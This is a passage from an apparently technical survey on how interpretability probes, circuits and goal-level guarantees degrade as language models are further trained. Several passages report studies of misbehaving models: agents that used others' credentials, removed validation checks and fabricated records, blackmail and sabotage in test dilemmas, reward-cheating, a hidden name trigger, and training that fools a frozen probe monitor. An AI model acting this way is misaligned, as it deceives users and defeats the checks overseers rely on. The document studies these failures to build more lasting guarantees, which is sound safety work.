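The probes that separated their examples worst at the start lost the most. A margin argument predicts this, since examples with similar scores are the first to change order. But four probes are too few to confirm this explanation, and Duan notes that two of the seven fine-tuning conditions retrained the model specifically on texts with personal information, which could also be the cause.

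The updated activations still held most of the information. In 42 combinations that Duan checked, new probes trained on these activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Another repair kept the old probe and required no labels. It ran the old and new networks on the same prompts, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the probe to the result. Of 216 probes, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them.

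A probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of the loss or reached an AUC above 0.70. This criterion was lenient, but the actual values were close to the originals. For personal information, the best repaired probes reached a typical AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reports a much faster decline. Probes fitted at one checkpoint fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 further training steps in all three networks tested. These appear to be small transformers that Dingeto trained from scratch on stories generated from templates. All their weights kept changing, whereas LoRA makes a restricted change to a large model that has already been trained. This difference may explain why the performance of Duan's probes fell much less.

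Here too, a realignment without labels fully restored the probes, using an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost probe performance. The drift theory for linear networks with weight decay predicts a pure rotation, so it does not fully describe these networks. A developer who allowed only rotations when refitting would have wrongly concluded that the variable was gone.

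Successfully realigning an old checkpoint with a new one does not show that the network has kept its mechanism, because a map can also align two networks that never shared any weights. Dingeto fitted affine maps between networks trained from different random seeds, and these worked in all six pairs.

Realignment also never uses the labels, so unlike refitting, it can't select whichever variable happens to match them. But probes only read activations, and neither researcher tested whether the network still used what the probes read. For the agent that came to follow a label, a realigned probe would still indicate the old preference.

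### Two circuits from one network

Two searches for a circuit in the same network can find different circuits. The difference between them is the noise floor. When an experimenter searches before and after an update, only a difference above that floor is evidence that the network changed.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined this noise in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, on three tasks, including the one with the repeated name. They drew 100 resamples of the data and ran the whole search on each. They also paraphrased the prompts and varied the search settings. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections found in both by the number found in either. This measure is strict, since two circuits of equal size that share half their connections score only 1/3.

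Every search method produced highly unstable circuits under nearly all of these variations, partly because the effect of a single component varies a lot from one input to the next, even when the experimenter computes it exactly. The search then selects different connections when the average effects differ only slightly.

The noise from later searches doesn't affect the tests of the 72 heads or the frozen probes, because those tests reused a circuit or probe chosen before the update. It doesn't affect the shortfalls in the table for GPT-2 small either, because the new circuit's score cancels out. The comparison between the 72 heads in Llama-7B and the 175 heads in the arithmetic models does depend on new searches, so some of the extra heads may be noise.

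The strongest claim that circuits move also depends on repeated searches. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B for ten epochs and searched for the task's circuit 20 times per epoch. For each connection between components, they estimated its effect I on the output. Their circuit distance adds up the absolute changes since the start:

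CD = Σ | I(before) − I(after) |.

The attention parts consistently moved farther than the MLP parts, which process each token separately. In Mistral-7B, they moved about two to three times as far. The attention parts moved farther for tasks that depend on attention, such as continuing a repeated sequence, than for recalling facts. Training on more tasks at once also increased the distance they moved.

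Sampling error could produce a similar pattern. If each estimated effect has a normally distributed error with standard deviation s, two estimates of an unchanged effect differ by 2s/√π, or 1.13s, on average. If the effect really shifts by s, the average difference rises only to 1.40s. These errors never cancel, because the distance adds up absolute values. If the estimates for attention were twice as noisy as those for the MLP parts, the attention distance would be twice as large as the MLP distance even if no effect had changed.

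Chen and colleagues compared circuits found from two random fifths of the data in the same network. In the Mistral-7B experiments, the rank correlation between the two was 0.47 to 0.88 for the attention parts and 0.66 to 0.95 for the MLP parts. They take a low correlation as a sign that the network has not yet consolidated what it learned, but it also means that the attention estimates are less reliable than the MLP estimates. Separating changes in the circuit from sampling noise would require comparing the circuit distance between two samples from a single checkpoint with the distance between checkpoints.

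Another of their experiments is harder to explain as noise. On an arithmetic task, they restricted training to 800 of the network's weight matrices. Choosing the matrices from the circuit found before training worked about as well as choosing them at random, but choosing them from the circuit of a network that had already gone through unrestricted fine-tuning worked clearly better. If circuit searches returned mostly noise, the later circuit should also have been no better than a random choice. The result suggests that the important components did change, at least for this task.

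### The course of the error over time

A few of these studies are more informative, but most compare a network only before and after training. A straight line, a levelling curve and a sudden jump all fit two points equally well, so these comparisons can't distinguish between the possible laws of growth.

In GPT-2 small, the original circuit's shortfall rose and then fell, which fits none of those three shapes. A linear bound is consistent with this result but would have predicted it poorly.

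Chen and colleagues also varied the amount of training data for the repeated-name task in Mistral-7B. The attention distance was 1.57 × 10⁻⁵ with 500 examples and 1.50 × 10⁻⁵ with 100,000. If the number of epochs and the batch size stayed the same, the second network took 200 times as many steps but ended no further from its start. Either the circuit moves early and then stops, or a large part of the measured distance is noise present from the beginning.

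Dingeto first trained Pythia-160M with an extra loss that made the presence of certain words easy for a linear probe to read. Dingeto then dropped the extra loss and trained the model on ordinary text for 2,000 more steps, fitting new probes at a few points along the way. The control model was never trained with the extra loss.

| Further steps | AUC after training with the extra loss | AUC of the control | Difference |
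|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 | 0.768 | 0.215 |
| 250 | 0.827 | 0.769 | 0.058 |
| 1,000 | 0.806 | 0.771 | 0.035 |
| 2,000 | 0.789 | 0.770 | 0.019 |

The advantage shrank by almost three quarters in the first 250 steps and much more slowly afterwards. If it had kept shrinking by the same proportion every 250 steps, it would have been about 0.001 after 1,000 steps, but it was 0.035. This could happen if part of the encoding is more fragile than the rest, as in the earlier example where only some interventions can break. A falling learning rate would also slow the decline.

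This result comes from a single run and concerns content that the network had encoded only because of the extra loss. The control model's probes hardly changed in 2,000 steps, so the curve may not apply to variables that a network needs for its ordinary task. When Dingeto applied the extra loss at every tenth step instead of dropping it, the AUC stayed at about 0.85.

The available measurements of frozen probes are too far apart to show how the probes' error grows during further training. A probe that is near chance after 1,500 steps may have failed gradually or within the first hundred steps, and it cannot get much worse.

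Sutter and colleagues recorded IIA curves during a language model's original training, but they fitted a new map at every checkpoint, so their results do not fill this gap. The closest evidence on a frozen map is still the before-and-after test by Prakash and colleagues, in which the score stayed level or rose.

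## What growing error does to a guarantee about goals

A goal-level guarantee is a property proved for the goal model and then claimed for the network. It carries over to the network as long as the abstraction error is smaller than the margin by which the goal model satisfies the property. Further training can increase the error while the margin stays the same, so a guarantee that was valid when the network was tested may no longer be valid later.

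### The transfer rule

Suppose the network is an assistant that either carries out a request or first asks the user. In its goal model, *Belief* is the probability it assigns to the user having approved the request, and *Choice* is 1 if it goes ahead and 0 if it asks. The goal model goes ahead only if *Belief* is at least 0.9. The developer makes the weaker promise that the network goes ahead only if *Belief* is at least 0.7.

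A high-level state is bad if it breaks the promise. The goal model keeps the promise with margin m if every state it reaches, in any context and under any covered intervention, is at least m away from every bad state. The distance between two states is the largest difference in any one variable. The margin here is 0.2, because *Belief* would have to fall by more than 0.2 to break the promise when the goal model goes ahead, and *Choice* would have to change by 1 when it asks.

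Under the transfer rule, if the worst-case error d_τ(L, H) is below m, the network's translated state is never bad in any context or under any covered intervention.

To prove it, let τ_U be the translation of contexts with the smallest error, and suppose that τ(L(u, i)) is bad for some u and i. The goal model's state H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) is at least m away from every bad state, so the gap e(i, u) is at least m. But no gap exceeds the worst-case error, which is below m, so τ(L(u, i)) cannot be bad.

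The covered interventions must include the empty one, which overwrites nothing, because the network runs without interventions in use. The rule also concerns *Belief* as τ computes it, so if a refitted τ tracks a different variable, the guarantee applies to that variable.

Many guarantees limit a score, such as expected harm. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the goal model's score stays below the limit by s, the margin is s/L. For a choice between options with different utilities, the margin is half the gap between the highest and second-highest utilities, as with logits.

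### Averages and accuracies

If a developer knows only the average error α, some violations are possible. Each violation is a gap of at least m, so if a share v of cases are violations, α is at least vm. Therefore

share of violations ≤ α/m.

With α = 0.01 and m = 0.2, the guarantee can fail in up to 5% of cases. The failure rate reaches 5% if predictions are off by exactly 0.2 in the failing cases and exactly right in all others.

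The cases covered by the 5% limit depend on how α averages the error. If α is the expected error for the worst intervention, as Beckers and colleagues define it, the limit holds for each intervention separately. If α also averages over the low-level ways of carrying out a high-level intervention, one of those ways may fail far more than 5% of the time. Beckers and colleagues' tail measure, with β set to m, directly limits the probability of a violation.

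If the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1 − p, violations occur in at most a share p of the interventions, and this limit requires no margin. It applies only to properties of the output, not to properties of *Belief*.

The share p of violations holds for the distribution of interventions in the test. If no case is more than C times as likely in deployment as in the test, then the failing cases together are also at most C times as likely, so at most a share Cp of deployment cases are violations. For example, if deployment uses only a tenth of the tested cases, all equally likely, C is 10, and an IIA of 0.98 (p = 0.02) allows up to 20% violations. The earlier limit based on total variation distance allows up to 92% here. If deployment includes even one case that the test could never have drawn, no finite C exists.

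In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) allow for new cases that lie close to old ones. They consider all distributions of outside circumstances within a given Wasserstein distance (roughly, how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another) of the observed data, and choose the map τ that minimises the largest error over this set. To keep the computation practical, they average over interventions, so a guarantee based on their error takes the form α/m for every distribution in the set. Their method applies to causal models with additive noise. It is designed for changes in circumstances, whereas training changes the equations, but they report that the learned maps were robust to some errors in the model's structure.

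### How long the guarantee lasts

Suppose the margin is 0.2, the worst-case error at the time of the test is 0.05, and each update adds 0.001. The number of updates before the error reaches the margin depends on how later updates change the existing error.

| Pattern | Error after t updates | Lifetime, margin 0.2 | Lifetime, margin 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors add | 0.05 + 0.001t | 150 | 350 |
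| Existing error also grows by 2% per update | 0.1 × 1.02ᵗ − 0.05 | 46 | 75 |
| Existing error shrinks by 2% per update | 0.05 | no limit | no limit |
| Added errors form a random walk | 0.05 + 0.001√t | 22,500 | 122,500 |

The two middle rows apply the recurrence for a revised goal model, with λ at 1.02 and 0.98. In the second row, doubling the margin adds only 29 updates, so a developer gains more by preventing the 2% growth than by proving a stronger property. In the third row, each update removes 0.001 (2% of 0.05) and adds 0.001, so the error stays at 0.05. If each update added more than 0.004, the error would eventually pass 0.2 in this row too.

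The first three rows follow from upper bounds on the error, but the last is only a typical value. A random walk in one dimension has about a 63% chance of crossing the margin by update 22,500. A developer who accepts a 5% risk of crossing can rely on the guarantee for only about 4,500 updates. That is still thirty times as long as in the first row, but relying on it requires evidence that the changes point in random directions.

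These figures show when the proof stops working. The network may satisfy the guarantee for much longer, because the errors may be in a harmless direction or far from any bad state. In the example, an error that raises *Belief* when the assistant goes ahead never violates the guarantee, however large it is.

If 0.05 and 0.001 describe the average error instead, the guarantee is weak from the start. In the first row, the limit on violations is 25% at the time of the test, 50% after 50 updates, and 100% after 150. To keep the limit below 1%, the developer would need an average error below 0.002.

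How long the guarantee lasts also depends on what counts as an update. If each monthly fine-tuning run adds 0.001, the guarantee in the first row holds for more than twelve years of training, but if each gradient step adds that much, it stops holding early in an ordinary run.

### Guarantees without a margin

Some properties have no margin. Suppose a developer proves that the goal model gives an honest answer a higher utility than a pleasing one, but doesn't prove how much higher. The utilities could be 0.500 and 0.499, and an error slightly above 0.0005 in each could reverse their order. A strict preference therefore has a margin only if the developer also proves a minimum gap. Exact indifference can't have a margin, because any change in one utility that the other doesn't share creates a preference. For example, such a change would give an agent that is supposed not to care whether someone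 switches it off a preference about it.

Rankings without utilities are similar, but some preferences are more robust than others. If two outcomes are k places apart, reversing them puts at least k pairs in the wrong order: the two outcomes themselves, and each of the k − 1 outcomes between them with at least one of the two. The preference therefore holds as long as fewer than k pairs are in the wrong order.

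In the earlier example with eight possible answers, at most 3 of the 28 pairs were in the wrong order. Just after an upgrade by honesty, the goal model ranks the four honest answers above the four dishonest ones. The network could rank a dishonest answer first only if at least four pairs were wrong, one for each honest answer, so the developer can guarantee that the network's top answer is honest. The developer can't guarantee that every honest answer ranks above every dishonest one, because a single wrong pair is enough to swap the fourth and fifth answers.

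Claims that something never happens cause a different problem. For example, the agent with two doors never picks the door it believes the unwanted parcel is behind. It chooses either left or right, so the distance between a correct and an incorrect choice is 1, and the margin is formally 1 as well. But the worst-case error can then only be 0 or 1, so a single failing input raises it to 1 without it first passing through small values that could serve as a warning.

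A guarantee that a network will "never" violate a goal requires the probability of a violation to be exactly 0, so any positive error allows a violation. The developer then has to choose a tolerable rate and consider how often the network acts. If it makes 100,000 decisions a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation within a week is about 50%.

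Developers can often avoid these problems by building a margin into the goal model. The assistant's guarantee had the form "never go ahead below 0.7", and the goal model left a margin by stopping at 0.9. The drawback is that an assistant built to match this model asks for approval more often than the guarantee requires.

### An agent that searches

Average error and IIA describe cases drawn at random, but an agent that plans picks its cases. Suppose a network considers n plans, misjudges each with probability p, and carries out the one it rates highest. The chosen plan can be misjudged only if at least one of the n is, so the probability that it is misjudged is at most np. Searching over n plans is therefore like moving to a distribution with C = n.

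The actual probability comes close to this limit when the mistakes are overrated bad plans, because the agent then picks those plans. With p = 0.001 and 1,000 independent plans, at least one plan is misjudged 63% of the time, even though a test on random plans would have found the network reliable in 99.9% of cases.

A margin that is large enough when an agent compares a few plans may be too small when it compares many. Suppose the goal model rates every forbidden plan 0.2 below the best permitted one, and the network's rating of each forbidden plan has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The network will then rate about one forbidden plan in 32,000 above the best permitted one. An agent that considers three forbidden plans will almost never find such a plan, but an agent that considers a million will find about 32.

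A worst-case bound doesn't have this weakness. If the network's rating of each plan is within e of the goal model's, the chosen plan is at most 2e worse than the best one by the goal model's ratings. This holds for any number of plans, because the network's rating can be at most e too low for the best plan and at most e too high for the chosen one. If every forbidden plan is more than 2e worse than the best permitted one, the agent never chooses a forbidden plan.

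Developers can search for failures as well. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, some serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine use, so the company gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to look for them. These agents change the task and its environment, observe how the model responds, and adapt their next attempt. They found models that used other people's credentials, removed validation checks that blocked them, and made up replacement records without telling the user. The search produces a list of failures rather than a failure rate, so its result can't be used as p, but one genuine case disproves a claim that something never happens.

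### What narrow training does to goals

The lifetimes in the table assume that each update adds about the same small error. Several studies have measured how training on a narrow set of examples changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. They report rates of bad behaviour, not abstraction error, because none specified a goal model and a map. If a developer's goal model predicts good behaviour, the rate of bad behaviour is the share of ordinary runs on which that prediction fails. Predictions about internal variables might fail more or less often.

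In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example can start to behave badly on unrelated questions. The effect isn't limited to harmful traits. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4.1 learned 208 outdated bird names from an 1838 book and took on a broad 19th-century persona.

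Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven across questions. They also measured how fine-tuning shifted activations, and found that the shifts on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on the evaluation prompts.

This is consistent with the additive bound, because α_t in that bound is the largest shift over all covered inputs, including those unrelated to the training data. But a developer who estimates α_t from inputs that resemble the training data could underestimate it badly. The overlap also makes the random-walk row less plausible for this kind of training, since several narrow runs may shift the activations in similar directions.

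In other cases, a lot of training has changed surprisingly little. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested the language model Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, then trained it on various datasets.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
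| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Three million tokens of advice, in which the AI never faces a dilemma itself, had a larger effect than thirty million tokens of near-copies of the test. Before training on the advice, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%. The amount of training is therefore a poor guide to how much an update changes a model's goals, and a developer can't assume 0.001 per update just because the updates are the same size.

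Training on the dilemmas also failed to reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. This illustrates the limit Cp, since a p near zero guarantees little about cases the test rarely draws. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar pattern in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

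An update that generalises poorly changes the network little outside the training context, so it adds little to an additive error bound there, and an existing guarantee lasts longer. But if the developer has revised the goal model to represent the network as honest everywhere, the commutation error is large wherever the training had no effect.

Alignment training sometimes generalises well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training runs of about 30 minutes on a single chip, each targeting one failure such as deception. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, the gains from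 training on documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning, although the reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness and so favoured the same behaviour.

The effect of an update can also depend on what the network learned before. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports on an experiment in which Chloe Li's team trained two copies of a model on different documents, then fine-tuned both on the same statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie de Meaux. The first copy's documents explained these tastes by pro-American values, and the second copy's by affordability. After fine-tuning, the first copy took pro-American positions on policy, while the second favoured accessible products in art and fashion. A developer therefore can't measure the error that a dataset adds to one network and use the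 same figure for another.

Clarke and colleagues showed experimentally that the effects of two datasets need not add up either. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, Qwen3-8B, on these lists, which contain no German. The copy never answered in German, and neither did a model trained only on ordinary lists, which the original model had written for other users. But a model trained on the 5,000 lists combined with 100,000 ordinary ones answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

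They explain this with a simple regression model. In the first dataset, the name and the task always occur together, so training can attribute the German to the task, and the model then shows nothing in ordinary conversation. The ordinary lists have the same task without German, which leaves only the name. The predicted strength of the trait when a prompt contains the name is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

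where n_p and n_c are the numbers of special and ordinary examples, and q is the similarity of their tasks, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, L is 0.03 for the 5,000 lists alone and 0.76 after adding the ordinary ones.

The pattern also appeared with a harmful trait. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on a grading criterion, under a system prompt that asked it only to pass the grading script. Under that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When these examples made up a fifth of the training set and the rest were the model's own ordinary answers, the rate was 15.7% under that prompt and 4.5% under a normal one.

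The chained bound remains valid for the combined run because it uses the change that this run causes. It would fail if a developer measured the change from each dataset in a separate run and added the two figures, since the separate runs each gave 0% and the combined run gave 72%. Clarke and colleagues mixed the datasets in a single run, so their results don't show the effect of training on one after the other.

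The German answers also show how a rare trigger can defeat a guarantee based on a failure rate. If one test prompt in 10,000 mentions Michael, the model answers in German in 0.0072% of cases, and a developer who tests 1,000 random prompts has a 93% chance of seeing no failure. For a user whose prompts all mention Michael, C is 10,000 and Cp equals the user's failure rate of 72%.

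## Rechecking and limiting the error during training

How long a goal-level guarantee lasts depends on how fast the abstraction error grows, which nobody can yet predict for a new dataset. A developer can instead remeasure the error at checkpoints or change the training to slow its growth. The compute needed for remeasuring is easy to calculate in advance, but the changes to training are harder to judge because each one limits only part of the error, and the network can still change elsewhere.

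### Certifying an average

Any score from a sample of interventions differs from the true value by chance. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee therefore defines the score as a mean over stated distributions,

θ = average of Y(x, i) over inputs x from D and interventions i from Π,

where Y is the result of a single test, between 0 and 1. If Y is 1 for a failed interchange intervention and 0 for a successful one, interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1 − θ.

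Suppose the experimenter fixes the number of tests n beforehand. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample mean then lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of θ with probability at least 1 − δ. An interval of ±0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 interventions, whatever the size of the network. If the intervals at 100 checkpoints must all hold together with 95% probability, each may fail with a probability of only 0.0005. That raises the number to about 41,500 per checkpoint, or 4.15 million in total.

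The developer may reuse the same 41,500 interventions at every checkpoint only if the results never influence the training. Once the developer undoes an update because it scored badly, the later networks depend on these interventions, and the next checkpoint needs a new sample.

Hoeffding's interval also fails if an experimenter checks the score every few hundred tests and stops when it looks good. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which give an interval for every n. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these intervals contain θ. The simplest version allows the nth interval an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²), and these probabilities add up to δ. Reaching ±0.01 then takes about 139,400 interventions, 7.6 times as many as when n is fixed in advance.

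A second version needs far fewer tests when failures are rare. For each candidate failure rate m, a hypothetical gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on every test at odds that are fair if m is correct. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching a capital of 20 is at most 5%, so the experimenter can rule out any m for which the capital reaches 20. With the betting limits that Asiaee uses, ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 600 tests if the network never fails. If the 5% chance of error is split equally among 100 checkpoints, each checkpoint needs about 1,520 tests.

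Asiaee tried both versions on a network that recognises handwritten digits, comparing it with reduced networks that kept some of the 512 units in one layer. Each test replaced the values of a random selection of the retained units with their values on another image. When the chance of replacing a unit was 10%, the best reduced network with 256 units agreed with the original in 99.0% of tests. Certifying at least 90% agreement took 64 tests with betting and 1,141 with the Hoeffding sequence. When the chance was 50%, the same reduced network agreed in only 68.9% of tests, and none of the twelve reduced networks reached 90%. A certificate therefore applies only to the stated Π.

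In GPT-2 Small, Asiaee tested sets of 3 to 13 attention heads on the task of completing a sentence with the name that occurs only once in it. Copying the heads' activations from an intact prompt into a run on a corrupted one restored 96% to 97% of the difference between the two names' logits. For the set of 13, the betting method certified a recovery of at least 95% after 357 tests, while the Hoeffding sequence had not done so after 2,000. The experiment measured the effect of a set of heads and did not test the predictions of a high-level model.

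### Sampling where failures are likely

After finding a few failures, an experimenter may want to test more interventions like them, but a plain average would then overstate the failure rate. Asiaee corrects for this by drawing each intervention from a mixture,

q = (1 − α)Π + αq̃,

where q̃ favours suspected failures, and multiplying each result by Π(i)/q(i). The weighted average still estimates θ, and no weight exceeds 1/(1 − α). If a patch makes up one in 10,000 draws under Π and a tenth of the draws under q̃, then with α = 0.3 it comes up about once in 33 draws. But somebody has to suspect that patch first.

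In Asiaee's own comparison, which used five runs for each setting, directed sampling, which learns from past failures, needed more tests than drawing from Π. Showing that a poor match was below 70% took a median of 118 tests with directed sampling and 88 with draws from Π. Certifying that a better match was above 90% took 3,800 tests with directed sampling and 1,217 with draws from Π. Directed sampling is more useful for finding rare failures than for estimating how common they are.

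### Rare failures and slow drift

Sampling cannot certify a worst-case error. That error is set by the worst combination of input and intervention, and a sample that misses this combination gives the same results whether the gap there is 0 or 1. If one combination in 100,000 fails, 18,400 random tests have an 83% chance of finding no failure. Certifying the worst case requires either testing every combination, as in the hand-built equality network, or proving a limit on how much the gap can change between tested points.

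Sampling can also bound the highest expected error among a list of patches. For a list of 20, testing each patch on about 33,400 random inputs gives 20 intervals of ±0.01 that all hold with 95% probability. The largest upper end is then a bound on the expected error of every patch on the list.

Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one can miss slow drift. Suppose IIA starts at 0.98 and falls by 0.0005 between checkpoints. With intervals of ±0.01, neighbouring intervals will almost always overlap, so these comparisons show nothing unusual. After 100 such steps IIA is 0.93, and the first and last intervals can't overlap if both contain the true values. The developer should therefore keep the first network and compare every later one with it.

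Running the same interventions on both networks makes this comparison more precise. With 2,000 interventions per network, separate intervals are ±0.03, too wide to reveal a fall of one percentage point. But if training turns 1% of the interventions from successes into failures and none the other way, the paired results will show about 20 changes, all in the same direction. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of 20 successes becoming failures with no change the other way would be about one in a million. Asiaee recommends this pairing for comparing two explanations of one network, and the same reasoning applies to comparing how well one explanation fits two networks.

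### Training on interchange interventions

The test can also become part of the training. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced interchange intervention training (IIT). Each step carries out an interchange intervention and compares the network's output with the high-level model's prediction:

L_IIT = sum over base b and source s of Loss( high-level output, network's patched output ).

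Gradient descent then reduces this loss. The gradient passes through both runs, so for weights before the patch it has one term from the base run and one from the source run. If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the high-level model is an exact abstraction for interchange interventions on that variable.

Their smallest example computes whether two inputs are both true, with

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂, h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂,

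and answers True if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1. It gets all four inputs right. But with base (0, 1) and source (1, 0), copying h₁ gives 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and the answer False, while the high-level model predicts True. Six of the 32 possible interventions fail in this way, for an IIA of 81.25%. A single IIT update raised it to 100%.

Geiger and colleagues used the method to give networks a structure they lacked. To preserve an existing match, a developer could add the same loss to the fine-tuning objective. This would also discourage harmless rotations of the hidden layer, because the loss requires the assigned neurons to keep their roles.

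The loss gives a bound on failures, which follows from the definition of cross-entropy. When the network's top answer is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most ½, so the loss for that intervention is at least ln 2. If the average loss is ℓ, then

1 − IIA ≤ ℓ / ln 2.

An average loss of 0.007 therefore guarantees an IIA of about 0.99, but only on the interventions included in the average. An experiment with pictures of four handwritten digits shows how much this restriction matters. In each picture, the top-left digit selects one of the other three as the answer. Certain digits appeared in certain places only in the test pictures, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right.

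| Training | IIA, training pictures | IIA, test pictures | Correct answers, test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.80% | 20.60% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with extra pictures made by swapping digits | 98.90% | 92.00% | 90.90% |
| IIT, patching each position only from the same position | 99.47% | 16.88% | 0.09% |
| IIT, also patching between positions | 99.00% | 94.85% | 93.93% |

The third network had the highest IIA in training and the lowest in the test. Patching between positions helped because it put activations for a digit, such as 1, in positions where that digit never appeared in the training pictures. In another experiment, on logical relations between sentences, a language model trained on extra examples answered perfectly but had a very low IIA, so correct answers on new inputs could not replace the interventions. IIT brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100%.

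Before training starts, the developer also has to decide which neurons stand for which variable. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies IIT to glucose forecasts for people with diabetes, notes that this choice can change the results.

### Neurons outside the map

IIT patches only the neurons to which the map assigns a variable. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers with IIT until they reached an IIA of 100% on validation data, and found that components outside the intended circuit still affected the output. Their remedy, strict IIT, also patches a component outside the circuit with its value on another input, and adds a second loss that penalises the network if its answer to the base input is no longer correct.

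With both losses, the networks scored 100% on the original test and the new one. Gupta and colleagues then tried kinds of intervention not used in training. Setting components to their average value confirmed that only the circuit affected the output, but when they set components to zero, those outside the circuit affected it too.

Strict IIT only makes the effect of the outside components constant on inputs from the task, so they can still make a fixed contribution that the network relies on. If zeroing removes such a contribution, the circuit is an incomplete description of the network. The result may instead reflect a problem with zeroing, which many researchers consider unreliable because it can put a network into states it never enters by itself. The networks are also tiny, and each implements one algorithm. Nobody has shown that the method keeps a goal model intact in a large language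 model during months of fine-tuning.

### Staying close to the old network

A simpler approach needs no high-level model. The developer adds a penalty λ‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ stands for the old weights and θ for the new ones. If the task loss can't be negative and training ends with a total loss no higher than at the start, then

‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ √( ℓ₀ / λ ),

where ℓ₀ is the task loss at the start. This limits the change for every input and intervention, including those that nobody tests, but the limit may be too loose to use. Evans and Tanner's estimate for an image classifier gives an idea of the scale. To protect a logit gap of 2.55, the weights could move by at most about 0.0032. With a starting loss of 2, λ would have to be about 200,000, which would probably stop the network from learning anything.

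Distance in weights is also a poor measure of harm. In the thirteen-variable equality network, doubling the first-layer weights left the match exact, but the squared distance is 8. The squared distance is only 0.0002 for the last-layer change that made the network always output True, so the penalty is 40,000 times as large for the harmless change.

Developers can instead penalise changes in the output, usually with the KL divergence between the old and new networks' answers on a fixed set of prompts. By Pinsker's inequality, a small average divergence limits how much the answers to such prompts change, but it doesn't limit changes in the network's internal computation. In the earlier example of a rotating hidden layer, the output never changes, so the error under a frozen map can grow to its maximum without increasing the penalty.

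Also comparing the two networks on patched runs would close this gap for the patches included in the penalty. The old network then takes the place of the high-level model in IIT. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss of this kind to tie part of an explanation-writing system to a frozen classifier. At each step, it patches a random 20% of the neurons in both networks and penalizes the distance between the two sets of weights. Its theorem assumes that the weights end up equal, but training only brings them closer together, so the theorem does not bound the remaining error.

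All these penalties hinder an update meant to change the network's goals. For such an update, the developer has to revise the goal model first and then penalise departures from the revised version.

### Training against probes

Another option is to train the network on the reading of a probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares three ways of doing this. The experiments on harmfulness used Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B from which the researchers had removed the habit of refusing. The experiments on honesty used Qwen3-14B. At each step the model wrote answers, and the loss for each token was

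max(0, 1 + z),

where z is the probe's score, positive for harmful or dishonest text. A KL penalty kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but a judge model still rated the harmfulness of the answers above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmful and harmless activations had shifted together across the probe's boundary and were still easy to tell apart. The frozen map now translated harmful states as harmless, so training had produced the abstraction error that the probe was meant to detect.

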